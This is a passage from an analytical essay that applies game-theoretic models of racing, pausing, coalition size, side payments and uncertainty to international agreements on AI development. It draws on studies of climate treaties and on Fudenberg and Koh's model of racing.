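Firms can also start pacing too late. Suppose the hazard jumps to 0.9 at the threshold and the other numbers stay as before. Two firms that are level with each other will then pause to let safety catch up only if they are no more than about 0.06 beyond the threshold. Racing covers that distance in 0.12 units of time, during which each firm's own progress raises its profit by only 28 percent. Beyond that point, waiting is no longer worthwhile, and even firms following the pacing strategy race forever.

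Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some parameters, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Two firms that trusted each other might choose that arrangement, and the public would bear much of the risk.

### What a third developer would do

Neither model predicts membership, because both have only two players. Roussel and colleagues suspect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, but they do not model that case.

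The effect of a third developer depends on how the developers' risks combine. One racing developer may be enough to cause disaster, in which case racing by others makes no difference. Or each racing developer may add its own share of the risk, as in the baseline model, where safety depends on everyone's total effort. Suppose racing is worth 1 to the developer that does it, and the expected loss to each developer if all three race is 1.8. The payoffs below are measured relative to a world in which nobody races.

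| Who races | One racer is enough: racer / others | Risk adds up: racer / others |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| one developer | −0.8 / −1.8 | 0.4 / −0.6 |
| all three | −0.8 / none | −0.8 / none |

If one developer racing is enough to create the full danger, a developer that leaves an agreement of three loses 0.8, so the full agreement is stable and nobody free-rides. But an agreement of two is useless, because if the third developer races, the other two face the full danger anyway and each does better by racing too.

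If the risks from each developer's racing add up, the third developer gains 0.4 by racing while the other two hold back. The other two still prefer to keep their agreement, since each gets −0.6 with it and −0.8 if all three race. The result is a stable agreement between two developers with the third free-riding, as the baseline model predicts.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most advanced firm. Adding a third firm should therefore resemble the case where one racer is enough to create the danger, at least if the third firm can reach the front. A third firm well below the threshold would be harmless for now. An agreement of this kind therefore has to include every developer that could soon pass the threshold, but need not include the rest.

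Each additional developer makes such an agreement harder to start. Suppose that a developer gains 1 by racing, that everyone loses 4 if at least one developer races, and that each developer expects each of the others to hold back with the same independent probability. Holding back is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will hold back is more than one in four. The confidence a developer needs in each of the others is therefore 25 percent with two developers, 50 percent with three, 71 percent with five, and 86 percent with ten.

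*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds something similar in a race where teams copy whichever strategy does better. Teams that ignore safety develop faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, the teams would collectively be better off playing safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 percent, whatever their number. But safe behaviour is likely to take over only when the risk exceeds 78 percent with two teams and, by the same formula, 88 percent with three and 94 percent with five. With more teams, it becomes more likely that at least one ignores safety and wins. The results for such short races barely change if the setback also hurts the careful teams.

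AI probably involves both risks that a single developer could cause and risks that add up across developers. One developer may be enough to lose control of a superintelligent system, so a treaty on superintelligence might need to include every capable developer. Everyday accidents and misuse of widely available models are more likely to be cumulative, so each developer that adopts a standard does some good. An agreement on routine testing could therefore be useful with a few members, but it would be vulnerable to free-riding.

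When one developer is enough to cause the shared disaster, every capable developer can defeat the agreement's purpose by staying out, and can therefore hold out for a side payment. If the others usually pay, each will want to join last.

### Why sceptics expect racing anyway

Sceptics doubt that governments and companies fear a disaster enough to restrain themselves. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued in 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a reason for a country not to stop alone, but it leaves open whether both countries would stop together, because stopping alone is also a mistake in a coordination game.

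A stronger objection is that the models assume a high risk. At a risk of 15 percent, two equal states with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1 will join a mutual pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the risk is only 5 percent but racing gives the same boost in speed, losing control has to be 6.8 times as bad, and at 1 percent about 38 times. A leader who expects losing control to cause human extinction might accept even the last figure, though one who thinks it would probably cause a serious but recoverable accident would not.

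Decision-makers may also have short horizons. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face a four-year election cycle, which favours policies with quick results. If the danger grows as AI advances, such leaders, like Fudenberg and Koh's impatient firms, give too little weight to the greater danger that comes later. Voters may push the other way, since in one poll 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But respondents gave up nothing by answering, and they were not asked whether they would accept a Chinese lead.

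The size of the prize is as uncertain as the risk. Some researchers doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage. If they are right, a less harmful disaster would be enough to make both states pause, as in the bottom row of the table for equal states. Sceptics tend to assume a small danger and a very large prize. This is hard to defend if both come from the same capabilities, because a system powerful enough to give one country lasting supremacy would also do enormous damage if that country lost control of it. A government could still expect an enormous prize and a low risk of losing control, in which case it will race in both models.

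## What changes when the players are unequal

A model with identical players can predict how many will join an agreement but not which ones. This is a serious gap for AI, because an agreement between the United States and China would do far more than one between two countries without a frontier developer. Letting the players differ in size fills part of this gap, and the resulting rule about who stays is even stricter than the limit of three members.

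### The size rule

Give each player a size P. A player that makes q units of effort, when everyone's effort adds up to Q, gets

P·Q − q²/(2P)

A larger player benefits more from safety because it has more to lose. It can also make a given effort more easily, because it spreads the work over more people and laboratories. If every player has a size of 1, the model is the same as the baseline model.

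An outsider of size P does P² units of effort. A member of the same size does S·P units, where S is the members' combined size, because each member counts the benefit to all members.

Now take a member of size P whose partners have a combined size of R. Because it belongs to the agreement, its partners do R·P more units than they otherwise would, which is worth P²R to it. It also does R·P more units itself. These are worth another P²R to it, but they cost it P²R + PR²/2. Its net gain from staying is therefore

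P²R − PR²/2 = PR(2P − R)/2

A member stays only if the other members' combined size (R) is at most twice its own (P). *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) derives this rule for countries that differ only in population.

With identical players, the rule gives the usual limit of three, since two partners are exactly twice the size of one member. If sizes differ, three players can't all stay, because the smallest would have to be at least as large as the average of the other two. At most two stay, and the largest player is always one of them. If the largest player is more than twice the size of the second-largest, no agreement forms.

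### Five unequal players

Suppose five players have sizes of 10, 6, 3, 1 and 1. The table shows what each player gets with no agreement, with an agreement between the two largest, and with an agreement among the three largest.

| Size of player | No agreement | Agreement of 10 and 6 | Agreement of 10, 6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 970 | 1,390 | 1,825 |
| 6 | 774 | 834 | 1,095 |
| 3 | 427.5 | 787.5 | 547.5 |
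| 1 (each) | 146.5 | 266.5 | 362.5 |

The two largest players form the only stable agreement. The smaller of the two, of size 6, gains 60 by staying, but would leave if its size were 4. The player of size 3 would lose 240 by joining, because its partners would together be more than five times its size and would expect a lot of effort from it.

The pair raises total effort from 147 units to 267. A full agreement would raise it to 441, so the pair captures about 41 percent of the possible gain. Five identical players with the same combined size would form an agreement of three and capture 30 percent. The difference is smaller when measured by total payoff, with the pair capturing 50 percent of the possible gain and the agreement of three capturing 45 percent. Unequal players also make more effort than identical ones without any agreement (147 units against 88), because a large player already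 bears much of the danger it creates.

In an unequal pair, the smaller member increases its effort proportionally more, from 36 units to 96, while the larger goes from 100 to 160. The model in *On Climate Agreements with Asymmetric Countries* (Mason, 2019) similarly predicts that small countries will make larger emissions cuts in proportion to their size. In the paper's experimental data, however, small countries cut less than predicted, and large countries bore most of the burden.

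The second member doesn't have to be the second-largest player. If there were also a player of size 5.5, the largest player could pair with it, and the player of size 6 would stay out. When several middle-sized players are close in size, the theory doesn't determine which of them joins.

These sizes are invented, and it is unclear what should count as size in AI. Chips, leading models and the number of people exposed to an accident could each give a different ranking. A time lag doesn't measure relative size either. Scher and colleagues put Chinese companies about six months behind American ones, but the gap in computing power could be much larger. Whatever the measure, an agreement between two powers is stable only if the smaller has at least a third of their combined size. If one country pulled far enough ahead, the other would do better to free-ride.

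### Testing the rule on carbon prices

If free-riding drives climate policy, large countries should do more than small ones even without a treaty, because more of the benefit stays inside their borders. In the model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price proportional to its population. The American price should therefore be about 2.6 times Japan's and 33 times Sweden's.

Schmidt and colleagues compared this prediction with carbon prices in 195 countries, mostly for 2020. They averaged each country's prices across its emissions and counted a missing price as zero. The average price per ton was $0.73 in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden, the reverse of the predicted order. Across all 195 countries, population had no significant relationship with the carbon price (p = 0.49). The result was the same when they left out China and India, and when they looked only at Europe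 or only at countries that had a carbon price. For the 40 countries with a price in the more detailed analysis, they still found no effect of size after controlling for income, emissions, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels, expected climate damage and other factors.

They conclude that the data do not support free-riding as the main explanation for weak climate policy. This is a problem for the size rule, which comes from the same model. But a carbon price is only one part of climate policy. The United States relies heavily on subsidies and regulation, so its low carbon price understates its climate effort. A sample of 40 countries might also miss a modest effect, though the model predicts an enormous one. The rule is probably best read as describing what free-riding would do on its own.

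The result also affects the choice of remedy. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that if governments mainly worry about their industries' competitiveness, a charge on imports from less regulated countries may work better than sanctions meant to force others into a club. For AI, the equivalent would be holding foreign models to the same safety rules as domestic ones. This would protect a country's developers without requiring any other government to join.

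### When stakes and capacity differ

Size combines two things that often come apart in AI. A country with a large population and no frontier developer has a great deal at stake but can contribute little restraint. Let v be a player's stake, meaning what each unit of safety is worth to it, and let e be its capacity, which is higher when effort is cheaper for it. Its payoff is then

v·Q − q²/(2e)

If its partners have a combined stake of V and a combined capacity of E, it stays if

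2v²E ≥ eV²

When stake and capacity are equal, this reduces to the size rule. In general, a player has more reason to stay if its stake is higher, and less if its capacity is higher, because the members will ask it to contribute more. A government that sees no danger in AI has a stake of zero, and it won't join if it has any capacity to contribute. Grabisch and colleagues similarly prove that, without a payment or penalty, a country unharmed by pollution never gains by joining an existing agreement.

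The rule also permits very large agreements. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) find in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements* that when countries differ both in what they gain from emitting and in the damage they suffer, many can join without side payments. But such agreements need members that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little damage, and these countries contribute hardly anything.

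If we add twenty small states to the five-player example, each with a stake of 0.04 and a capacity of 0.0001, all twenty join the pair. They join because the agreement assigns effort to the members that can make it most easily, which leaves the small states almost nothing to do. Membership rises from two to 22, but the members' combined effort rises only from 256 units to 269. The newcomers together contribute about 0.03 of a unit. The rest of the increase comes from the two large members, which now take the small states' interests into account.

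Even this has a limit, because the player of size 6 would leave if the newcomers' combined stake exceeded about 0.95. It would then be doing too much work on their behalf. Having many signatories without AI industries can therefore give the members that have them a reason to leave.

Helping a member build capacity can have a similar effect. If the capacity of one of the small states rose above about 0.00018, the others would expect more from it, and it would leave. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements among Asymmetric Countries and Welfare* (Sakamoto, 2011) finds that agreements of several sizes can be stable when countries have different technologies, and that transferring technology between them can shrink the agreement and leave the world worse off.

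### Paying others to join

A player with a lot to gain from an agreement can pay others to stay in it. This is pointless among identical players, since they all want to leave for the same reason, but it can work among unequal players if the members' combined payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by being the only one to leave. *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations* (McGinty, 2007) uses this test. Each member first receives what it could get by leaving, and the members then divide any surplus according to their ratios of benefit to cost.

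In the five-player example, side payments allow a stable agreement among the players of size 10, 6 and 3. The largest player gains 495 by staying. The second-largest would gain 39 by leaving and the third-largest 240, so the largest has to pay them at least 279 in total. It still ends up with 1,546, compared with 1,390 in the two-player agreement without side payments.

Several other agreements also pass the test.

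| Members | Side payments | Total effort of all five | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | no | 267 | 41 percent |
| 10, 6 and 3 | yes | 363 | 73 percent |
| 10, 6, 1 and 1 | yes | 333 | 63 percent |
| 10, 3, 1 and 1 | yes | 261 | 39 percent |

The last agreement has twice as many members as the unpaid pair but achieves slightly less, because it leaves out the second-largest player. That player can't join later, since the surplus would be too small to keep all five in. A government that spends its money on several easy recruits may therefore be unable to afford the one it needs most.

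In *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations Applied to Debris Mitigation*, Singer and Musacchio (2009) find the same pattern in a less artificial case. They apply McGinty's model to space debris, with twelve countries or groups of countries whose shares of launches range from 0.4 to 34 percent. Members agree to remove more of their old satellites from orbit. Of the 4,096 possible agreements, 1,280 are stable with side payments. The best has six members, the three with the most launches and the three with the fewest, and achieves 46 percent of what a full agreement would. The largest has eight members but achieves only 30 percent. In the best agreement, the country with the most launches pays all the others. Singer and Musacchio call this a proof of concept, and they chose the value of removing a satellite for illustration.

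#### Which differences make payments useful

*Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) studies two types of country. Without side payments, at most three countries of the same type cooperate, or one of each type if one country's damage from pollution is no more than about 40 percent greater than the other's. Side payments hardly help if the countries differ only in the cost of cutting emissions. If they differ in the damage they suffer, payments can support larger agreements the greater that difference is.

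Unequal costs don't create a surplus. In the model with stakes and capacity, if all k members have a stake of 1, their combined gain from leaving is proportional to (k − 1)(k − 3), as in the baseline. This is positive for any agreement with more than three members, so they cannot cover one another's losses from staying. A member with an unusually high stake gains enough from the others' effort to pay them for it.

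But its stake has to be very high. The next table shows the required stake as a multiple of the other members' stake when everyone has the same capacity.

| Members | One high-stake member pays | Two high-stake members pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 129.5 |

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge report the same figures for two payers but lower ones for a single payer, such as 3.7 for an agreement of four. Those lower figures seem to be a mistake, because at a stake of 4 the payer gains 43.5 by staying, which is less than the 45 the other three need between them.

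Two payers need higher stakes than one for payments to enlarge the agreement, because each is tempted to leave and let the other pay. With three or more high-stake members, payments can't enlarge it at all. So a single government that feared AI far more than the rest could create a fairly large agreement by paying others to join, but several equally worried governments might each wait for another to pay.

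The prospect of payment can also make governments hold out. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge discuss a 1997 model by Hoel and Schneider in which countries that might have joined without payment become less willing to once they expect it, and the agreement can end up smaller. They think this result depends on Hoel and Schneider's assumption that countries face a social penalty for staying out, which leads some to join without payment. AI agreements may well fit that assumption, because governments care about looking responsible.

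According to Schmidt and colleagues, Finus and McGinty showed in 2019 that differences between countries can enlarge an agreement, particularly if the countries that benefit most can also cut emissions most cheaply. In the five-player example, where stake and capacity rise together, the players would need another 324 to keep all five in the agreement. If the order of capacities were reversed, so that the player with the highest stake had the lowest capacity, they would need 951.

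This is discouraging for AI if the governments most worried about it are those without frontier developers. Those governments would have to pay the United States or China to slow down, and few could offer enough. Prospects would be better if the leading AI powers came to see themselves as the most exposed to its risks.

### Why the leader might stay out

Under the size rule, the largest player joins every agreement because it gains most from safety. But a country that is ahead in AI may expect to win a race, and joining could mean giving up the prize. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a calculation of this case for two states or blocs.

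Cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth 1.5, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and otherwise the leader wins with probability w, racing is worth

1.5 × 0.9 × w

to the leader. It should join if this is less than 1, which means that w must be below 74 percent.

With the values above, racing is worth 1.08 to a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning, so joining is not worthwhile. The leader would join if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17 percent, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39. If winning were worth 2, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 37.5 percent for the leader to join. The decision therefore depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe and the value of winning, which nobody can measure.

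The side that is behind can change the leader's mind by offering concessions. The table assumes that a concession is worth as much to the leader as to the side giving it up.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the laggard | Smallest concession needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.68 | 0.68 | none |
| 80 percent | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 95 percent | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

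At 80 percent, the laggard would keep 0.92 after compensating the leader, far more than the 0.27 it would expect from a race. The two sides together get 2 from cooperating and 1.35 from racing, however large the lead is. A bigger lead therefore changes how much compensation an agreement requires but doesn't make one impossible. An agreement becomes impossible only if winning is worth more than about 2.2, because the two sides together then get more from racing than from cooperating.

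In practice, the concession may be hard to make. The laggard could accept a smaller share of the world's AI chips or open its markets to the leader's companies, but the leader has to believe that these concessions will last. The calculation also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead, racing would appeal more to both sides, and the concession needed at 80 percent would rise from 0.08 to about 0.13, which would still leave plenty of room for a deal.

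In Roussel and colleagues' model, the opposite problem arises, and a large capability gap makes the laggard race while the leader pauses. The results differ because their leader can pause and still expect to win, whereas in the calculation above cooperation preserves the balance of power and nobody wins. An agreement that let the leader keep its advantage would be easier for the leader to join but harder for the laggard to accept.

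### Governments or companies

The prediction also depends on whether the players are countries or companies. Suppose the player of size 10 is a country with four companies of size 2.5, and the player of size 6 is a country with three companies of size 2. If the seven companies decide for themselves while the three smaller players stay as they are, total effort without an agreement falls from 147 units to 48, because each company counts only its own share of the danger and not its whole country's. The best stable agreement is then between three of the four larger companies, and it raises total effort to 85.5 units, compared with the 267 that the two governments achieved.

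This may even be too generous to the companies, because much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. That is a strong argument for making governments the members, provided they can bind their own developers. A bloc of governments can help in the same way. If the three smallest players acted as one player of size 5, they would still stay out of the pair's agreement but would make 25 units of effort instead of 11.

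Governments do not always act for their whole population. In a 2020 survey cited by Schmidt and colleagues, climate experts rated opposition from special interest groups as the most important obstacle to climate policy, well ahead of free-riding. AI companies could exert similar pressure, especially in a country whose government sees them as essential to its economic or military strength. The government might then weigh the drawbacks of an agreement much as its leading developers do.

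Where governments have not legislated on model testing, companies may be the more realistic players, since they can adopt a standard without waiting for a treaty. But a government that signs a limit on the speed of development has to restrain every developer on its territory, including any that thinks it is about to win. If it can't, the number of relevant players is the number of capable developers, however few governments have signed.

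## What changes when players are unsure of the danger and of each other

The players in the five-player example differ in size, but each knows the others' sizes, what safety is worth and what everyone else is doing. Governments deciding whether to join an AI agreement would have to guess at much of this. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, developers keep their newest models private for a while, and nobody can be sure how a rival sees the situation.

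A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis used the idea in 1969 to explain conventions, and the economist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical definition in 1976. If two governments each learn from their spies that the other is pausing, the pauses are not common knowledge, because neither government knows what the other has learned. The pauses would be common knowledge if an inspector announced them with both governments in the room.

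In the baseline model, the payoffs, the danger, and every player's actions and rationality are common knowledge. The model's free-riding result depends less on these assumptions than the more hopeful views do, because an outsider makes one unit of effort whatever it believes about the others. But a threat to end an agreement works only on players that believe it, and a player that fears a shared disaster may hold back only if it expects others to do the same.

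### A danger that everyone is equally unsure of

Suppose a unit of safety effort is worth either 0 or 2 to each player, with equal chances, instead of 1. If the players never find out which, they act on the average and three of them form an agreement, as before. If they find out before choosing their effort, they do nothing when effort is worthless and twice as much as they would on the average when it is worth 2. Each member of a three-member agreement among ten players then gets 23 on average instead of 11.5. Making effort more valuable still doesn't bring in a fourth member.

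Learning can change membership when the standard is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose there are ten players, adoption costs 10, and each adoption is worth either 5.5 or 1.5 to every player, with equal probability.

| When the players learn the benefit | Stable number of members | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| never | 3 | 75 |
| after joining, before adopting | 2 | 45 |
| before joining | 2 if the benefit is 5.5, 7 if it is 1.5 | 62.5 |

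Players that learn how much good each adoption does before joining form an agreement of 4.5 members on average, compared with three if they never learn, but their total payoff is lower. The three members that never learn adopt the standard whether the benefit is high or low, while only two informed players would adopt it when the benefit is high. Learning after joining gives the worst result because two members adopt the standard if the benefit is high and drop it if the benefit is low. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose has this timing, since its members would pause only after safety institutes had found an unacceptable risk.

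With other numbers, learning helps. If the benefit is either 1.5 or 0.2, the average is too low for even ten players to adopt the standard, so players that never learn the true benefit do nothing. If they learn it before joining, seven adopt the standard whenever the benefit is 1.5. Research into the danger might therefore help an agreement most when governments start out thinking the danger is small. The economists Charles Kolstad, Alistair Ulph, Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo have studied how the timing of learning affects pollution agreements.

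*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Murphy, 2010), a master's essay, considers a danger that becomes less predictable as countries pollute more. AI may be similar if more capable systems are harder to predict. Murphy cites two earlier studies, without an agreement, in which risk-averse countries pollute less under this kind of uncertainty, and this can even leave the world better off. When countries can choose whether to join an agreement, Murphy finds that the uncertainty can only reduce membership. Members may cut emissions by more than is best for the world to reduce the risk, which probably makes staying out more attractive.

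### An unknown danger threshold

Uncertainty does more damage when it concerns the threshold for disaster. Suppose ten players will each lose 20 in a disaster unless their combined safety effort reaches a threshold. Effort has no other benefit, and q units still cost q²/2. If everyone knows that the threshold is 30, the players can avert the disaster by each making three units of effort, at a cost of 4.5 each. No player would do less if the others made three units, because any cut would bring on the disaster. The players therefore don't need an agreement to enforce this effort, but they do need a way to coordinate on it, because doing nothing is also an equilibrium.

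Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 20 and 40, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit of effort reduces the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth 1 to each player. No player acting alone would make more than one unit of effort, and ten units in total are too few to reach even the bottom of the range. So nobody makes any effort, and the disaster is certain. If each made four units of effort, all ten would be safe, and the effort would lower each player's payoff by only 8.

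An agreement can avoid the disaster, but the usual free-riding returns. A stable agreement has six members, which each contribute six units of effort, while each outsider contributes one. Each member loses 18 and each outsider loses 0.5. A seventh player would lose about 14 by joining, so it stays out. None of the six members leaves, because the remaining five would find the task too demanding and give up.

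Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be has no such effect. If the loss is either 10 or 30 and the threshold is known to be 30, risk-neutral players still prefer to contribute three units of effort each. The threshold doesn't have to be known exactly either. If it lies within three units of 30, the ten players can together reach the top of the range, and none would want to cut its effort.

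Barrett has studied thresholds of this kind in climate treaties. Smyrniotis (2022), in *Coordinating Climate Action Under Uncertainty*, considers two countries that don't know whether one or both of them must act. If one is enough, each would like to leave the work to the other, and if both are needed, they have to coordinate. A government unsure whether its own restraint is needed therefore has both problems.

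Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its developers might lose control of it. A treaty can set a precise limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, but the point where the danger begins remains just as uncertain. A government that thinks this point is probably above the treaty limit will still be tempted to go slightly over the limit. Better evidence about where the danger begins could therefore strengthen an agreement more than better evidence about how bad the disaster would be.

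The example assumes that players choose their effort once, without seeing what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can watch each other. Both advance at the same speed until they stop for good. The risk of disaster exists only while at least one firm is advancing, as if disaster lay at some unknown level of technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of continuing outweighs the profit. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and stop too. They can do this without knowing where the danger begins, but only if they see each other clearly.

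### Private information about strength and costs

Players may also know things about themselves that others don't. In the earlier calculation of whether the leader should join, cooperation was worth 1 to each side, and racing was worth 1.35 times a side's chance of winning. An agreement was always possible because the two chances added to 100 percent. But if each side overrates its technology and believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 1.08 to cooperate. Cooperation is worth only 2 in total, so no division satisfies both. An agreement is possible only if the two estimates add to no more than about 148 percent.

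Each side could correct the other's estimate by revealing what it has built. A government that is ahead might do so to get better terms, but it could also give away secrets. One that is behind would rather be thought stronger than it is, so claims about secret projects are easy to disbelieve. However, *Racing to the Precipice* found that more information isn't always safer. Fudenberg and Koh also cite work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

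Side payments run into a similar problem when only the state being paid knows how much it would gain by staying out. Suppose an agreement is worth 350 to a leading state if a second state joins. The second state would gain either 100 or 300 by staying out, and only it knows which. The leader can offer 300, which is always enough and leaves it with 50. It can also offer 100, which would leave it with 250, but this works only if the second state's gain from staying out is 100. If the leader thinks the chance of this is above 20 percent, it makes the smaller offer. The agreement then fails whenever the gain from staying out is 300, even though both states could have been better off with it.

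A government can sometimes prove its intentions by taking an action that would be too damaging for a government with different intentions. Economists call this signalling. Suppose that being trusted is worth 3 to any government. If it opens its data centres to inspectors, an honest government loses 1 in secrecy, but a government hiding a training programme loses 5 because the inspectors would find it. Only the honest government opens them. The signal fails if an honest government also has military secrets in those data centres worth more than 3 to it, since both governments would then refuse and others could not tell which was honest.

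### Progress that rivals see late

A developer can train a model months before anyone outside the company hears of it. Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model of pacing. A new AI model stays internal for a fixed lag, L, before the rival can see it and before it earns profits or creates danger. This assumption may understate the danger, since an internal model could do harm before its release.

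Pacing again depends on the threat to race forever after a violation, but a firm can now race unnoticed for L units of time. The pacing rival advances only as fast as safety does, at speed g, while the cheating firm advances at speed 1. The cheating firm therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even after its rival starts racing.

To find the longest lag that pacing can survive, compare the value of cheating with the value of pacing. With the earlier numbers (α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and g = 1/2) and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of initial profit. Cheating is worth

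1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L)

With no lag, this would be 0.345, so cheating would not be worthwhile. It rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows. The two values are equal when L is about 0.61, a limit that Fudenberg and Koh call L*. Pacing is an equilibrium at shorter lags but not at longer ones. The same calculation for other hazards gives the following limits.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
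|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Transparency matters most at the intermediate hazard levels in the table. When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer to race regardless of transparency. When it is 1 or higher, a firm does better to keep pacing even if its rival could not detect a violation for years. Racing together is also an equilibrium at any detection lag, so prompt detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

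The lags are in the model's units of time, not in years. If a joint race doubled both firms' profits every year, a lag of 0.61 would be about ten and a half months. But the chance of disaster would then be 46 percent in each year beyond the safety threshold, and firms would value next year's profits at an eighth of this year's. The example shows how strongly the limit depends on the hazard, but a regulator can't use it to decide how often to inspect.

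Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An independent evaluator working inside each company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag. A firm might accept this out of self-interest, because a rival that can see it isn't cheating has less reason to cheat first.

### Doubts about what the other side believes

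Players can fail to cooperate even when each knows that cooperation would be best. Suppose a player gets 6 from racing, whatever its rival does. It gets x from pausing if the rival also pauses, and x − 10 if the rival races. If x is common knowledge, pausing together is an equilibrium when x is at least 6, and racing together is an equilibrium when x is at most 16. Above 16, a player does better by pausing even if its rival races.

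In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a situation of this kind, now known as the email game. Suppose x is 10 if the danger is serious, and racing is always best if it is slight. Only the first government learns whether the danger is serious. If it is, the first government's computer emails the second government's computer, which confirms receipt. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, but each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. Eventually one does, and the exchange stops.

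If the second government has received nothing, it assumes that the danger is probably slight, and races. If the first government has sent a message and received no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. The second government is therefore slightly more likely than not to have received nothing, in which case it will race. Pausing would be worth at most 4.98 on average to the first government, less than the 6 from racing, so it races too.

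The second government can apply the same reasoning after one message, the first after two, and so on. Even if twenty messages arrive, so that both governments know the danger is serious and each knows that the other knows, they will still race if they are rational. Real diplomats would probably not reason through twenty steps, but they do worry about how the other side will interpret a message.

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed a more general version, the global game, in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied it to currency crises. Suppose each government's estimate of x is off by a small random amount.

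A government whose estimate is well below 6 races. One whose estimate is only just above 6 knows that its rival's estimate could easily be lower. If the rival races, a lone pause costs 10, so it is safer to race as well. Every government can work this out, so those with slightly higher estimates race too. Similar reasoning applies from the other end. A government whose estimate is just below 16 expects a good chance that its rival will pause, so it pauses, and this encourages those with slightly lower estimates. The two chains meet where a government that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race is indifferent:

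x/2 + (x − 10)/2 = 6

This gives x = 11. When x is 10, both governments therefore race, although each would get 10 if both paused and gets only 6 when both race. Even if the errors in their estimates are tiny, the governments pause only when x is above 11.

The reasoning that leads governments to pause starts from the possibility that x is above 16. If pausing alone could never be worthwhile, governments would still race when x is below 11, but above 11 they could either race or pause. With AI, pausing alone may never be worthwhile if one racing developer is enough to cause a disaster.

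*The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) applies the method to countries choosing between fossil fuels and renewable energy, which becomes cheaper as more countries adopt it. Each country receives a private estimate of how much renewables help the environment. In some cases they all stay with fossil fuels even though they know they would all be better off switching. Other economists have assumed that countries will find the best equilibrium, or have used laboratory experiments, such as those by Barrett and Dannenberg, to see which equilibrium people reach.

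Heijmans's formula also covers larger groups. With n players, the switching point is the average of the values of x at which pausing just becomes worthwhile with no partner, with one partner, and so on up to n − 1 partners. If a pause pays off only when everyone pauses, that value is 6 when all the others pause and 16 otherwise. The switching point is then 16 − 10/n, which rises from 11 with two players to 14 with five and 15 with ten. Under common knowledge, pausing together is an equilibrium once x reaches 6, regardless of the number of players.

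Heijmans proposes a subsidy that works like insurance. A country that adopts renewables receives compensation if too few others follow, and nothing if they all do. In the example, a government that paused alone would receive 10. Pausing would then yield x whatever its rival did, so both would pause whenever x was above 6, and nobody would have to pay the subsidy. For AI, an insurer would be hard to find, because it would need enough money to make up for losing an AI race, and both governments would have to trust it to pay.

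### A rival that might never stop

A government may also doubt that its rival will ever respond to danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm either is rational or keeps racing whatever happens. The second type could represent a developer convinced that AI is harmless. Each firm knows only its own type, and news that a rival has stopped arrives after a random delay.

In the main numerical example, the danger is high enough that two firms known to be rational would both stop immediately if they could see each other. But if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, racing forever is also an equilibrium, and it makes the disaster certain.

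Suppose now that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 | either stop together or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | race forever |
| less than 0.56 | may stop, and it can pay to stop first |

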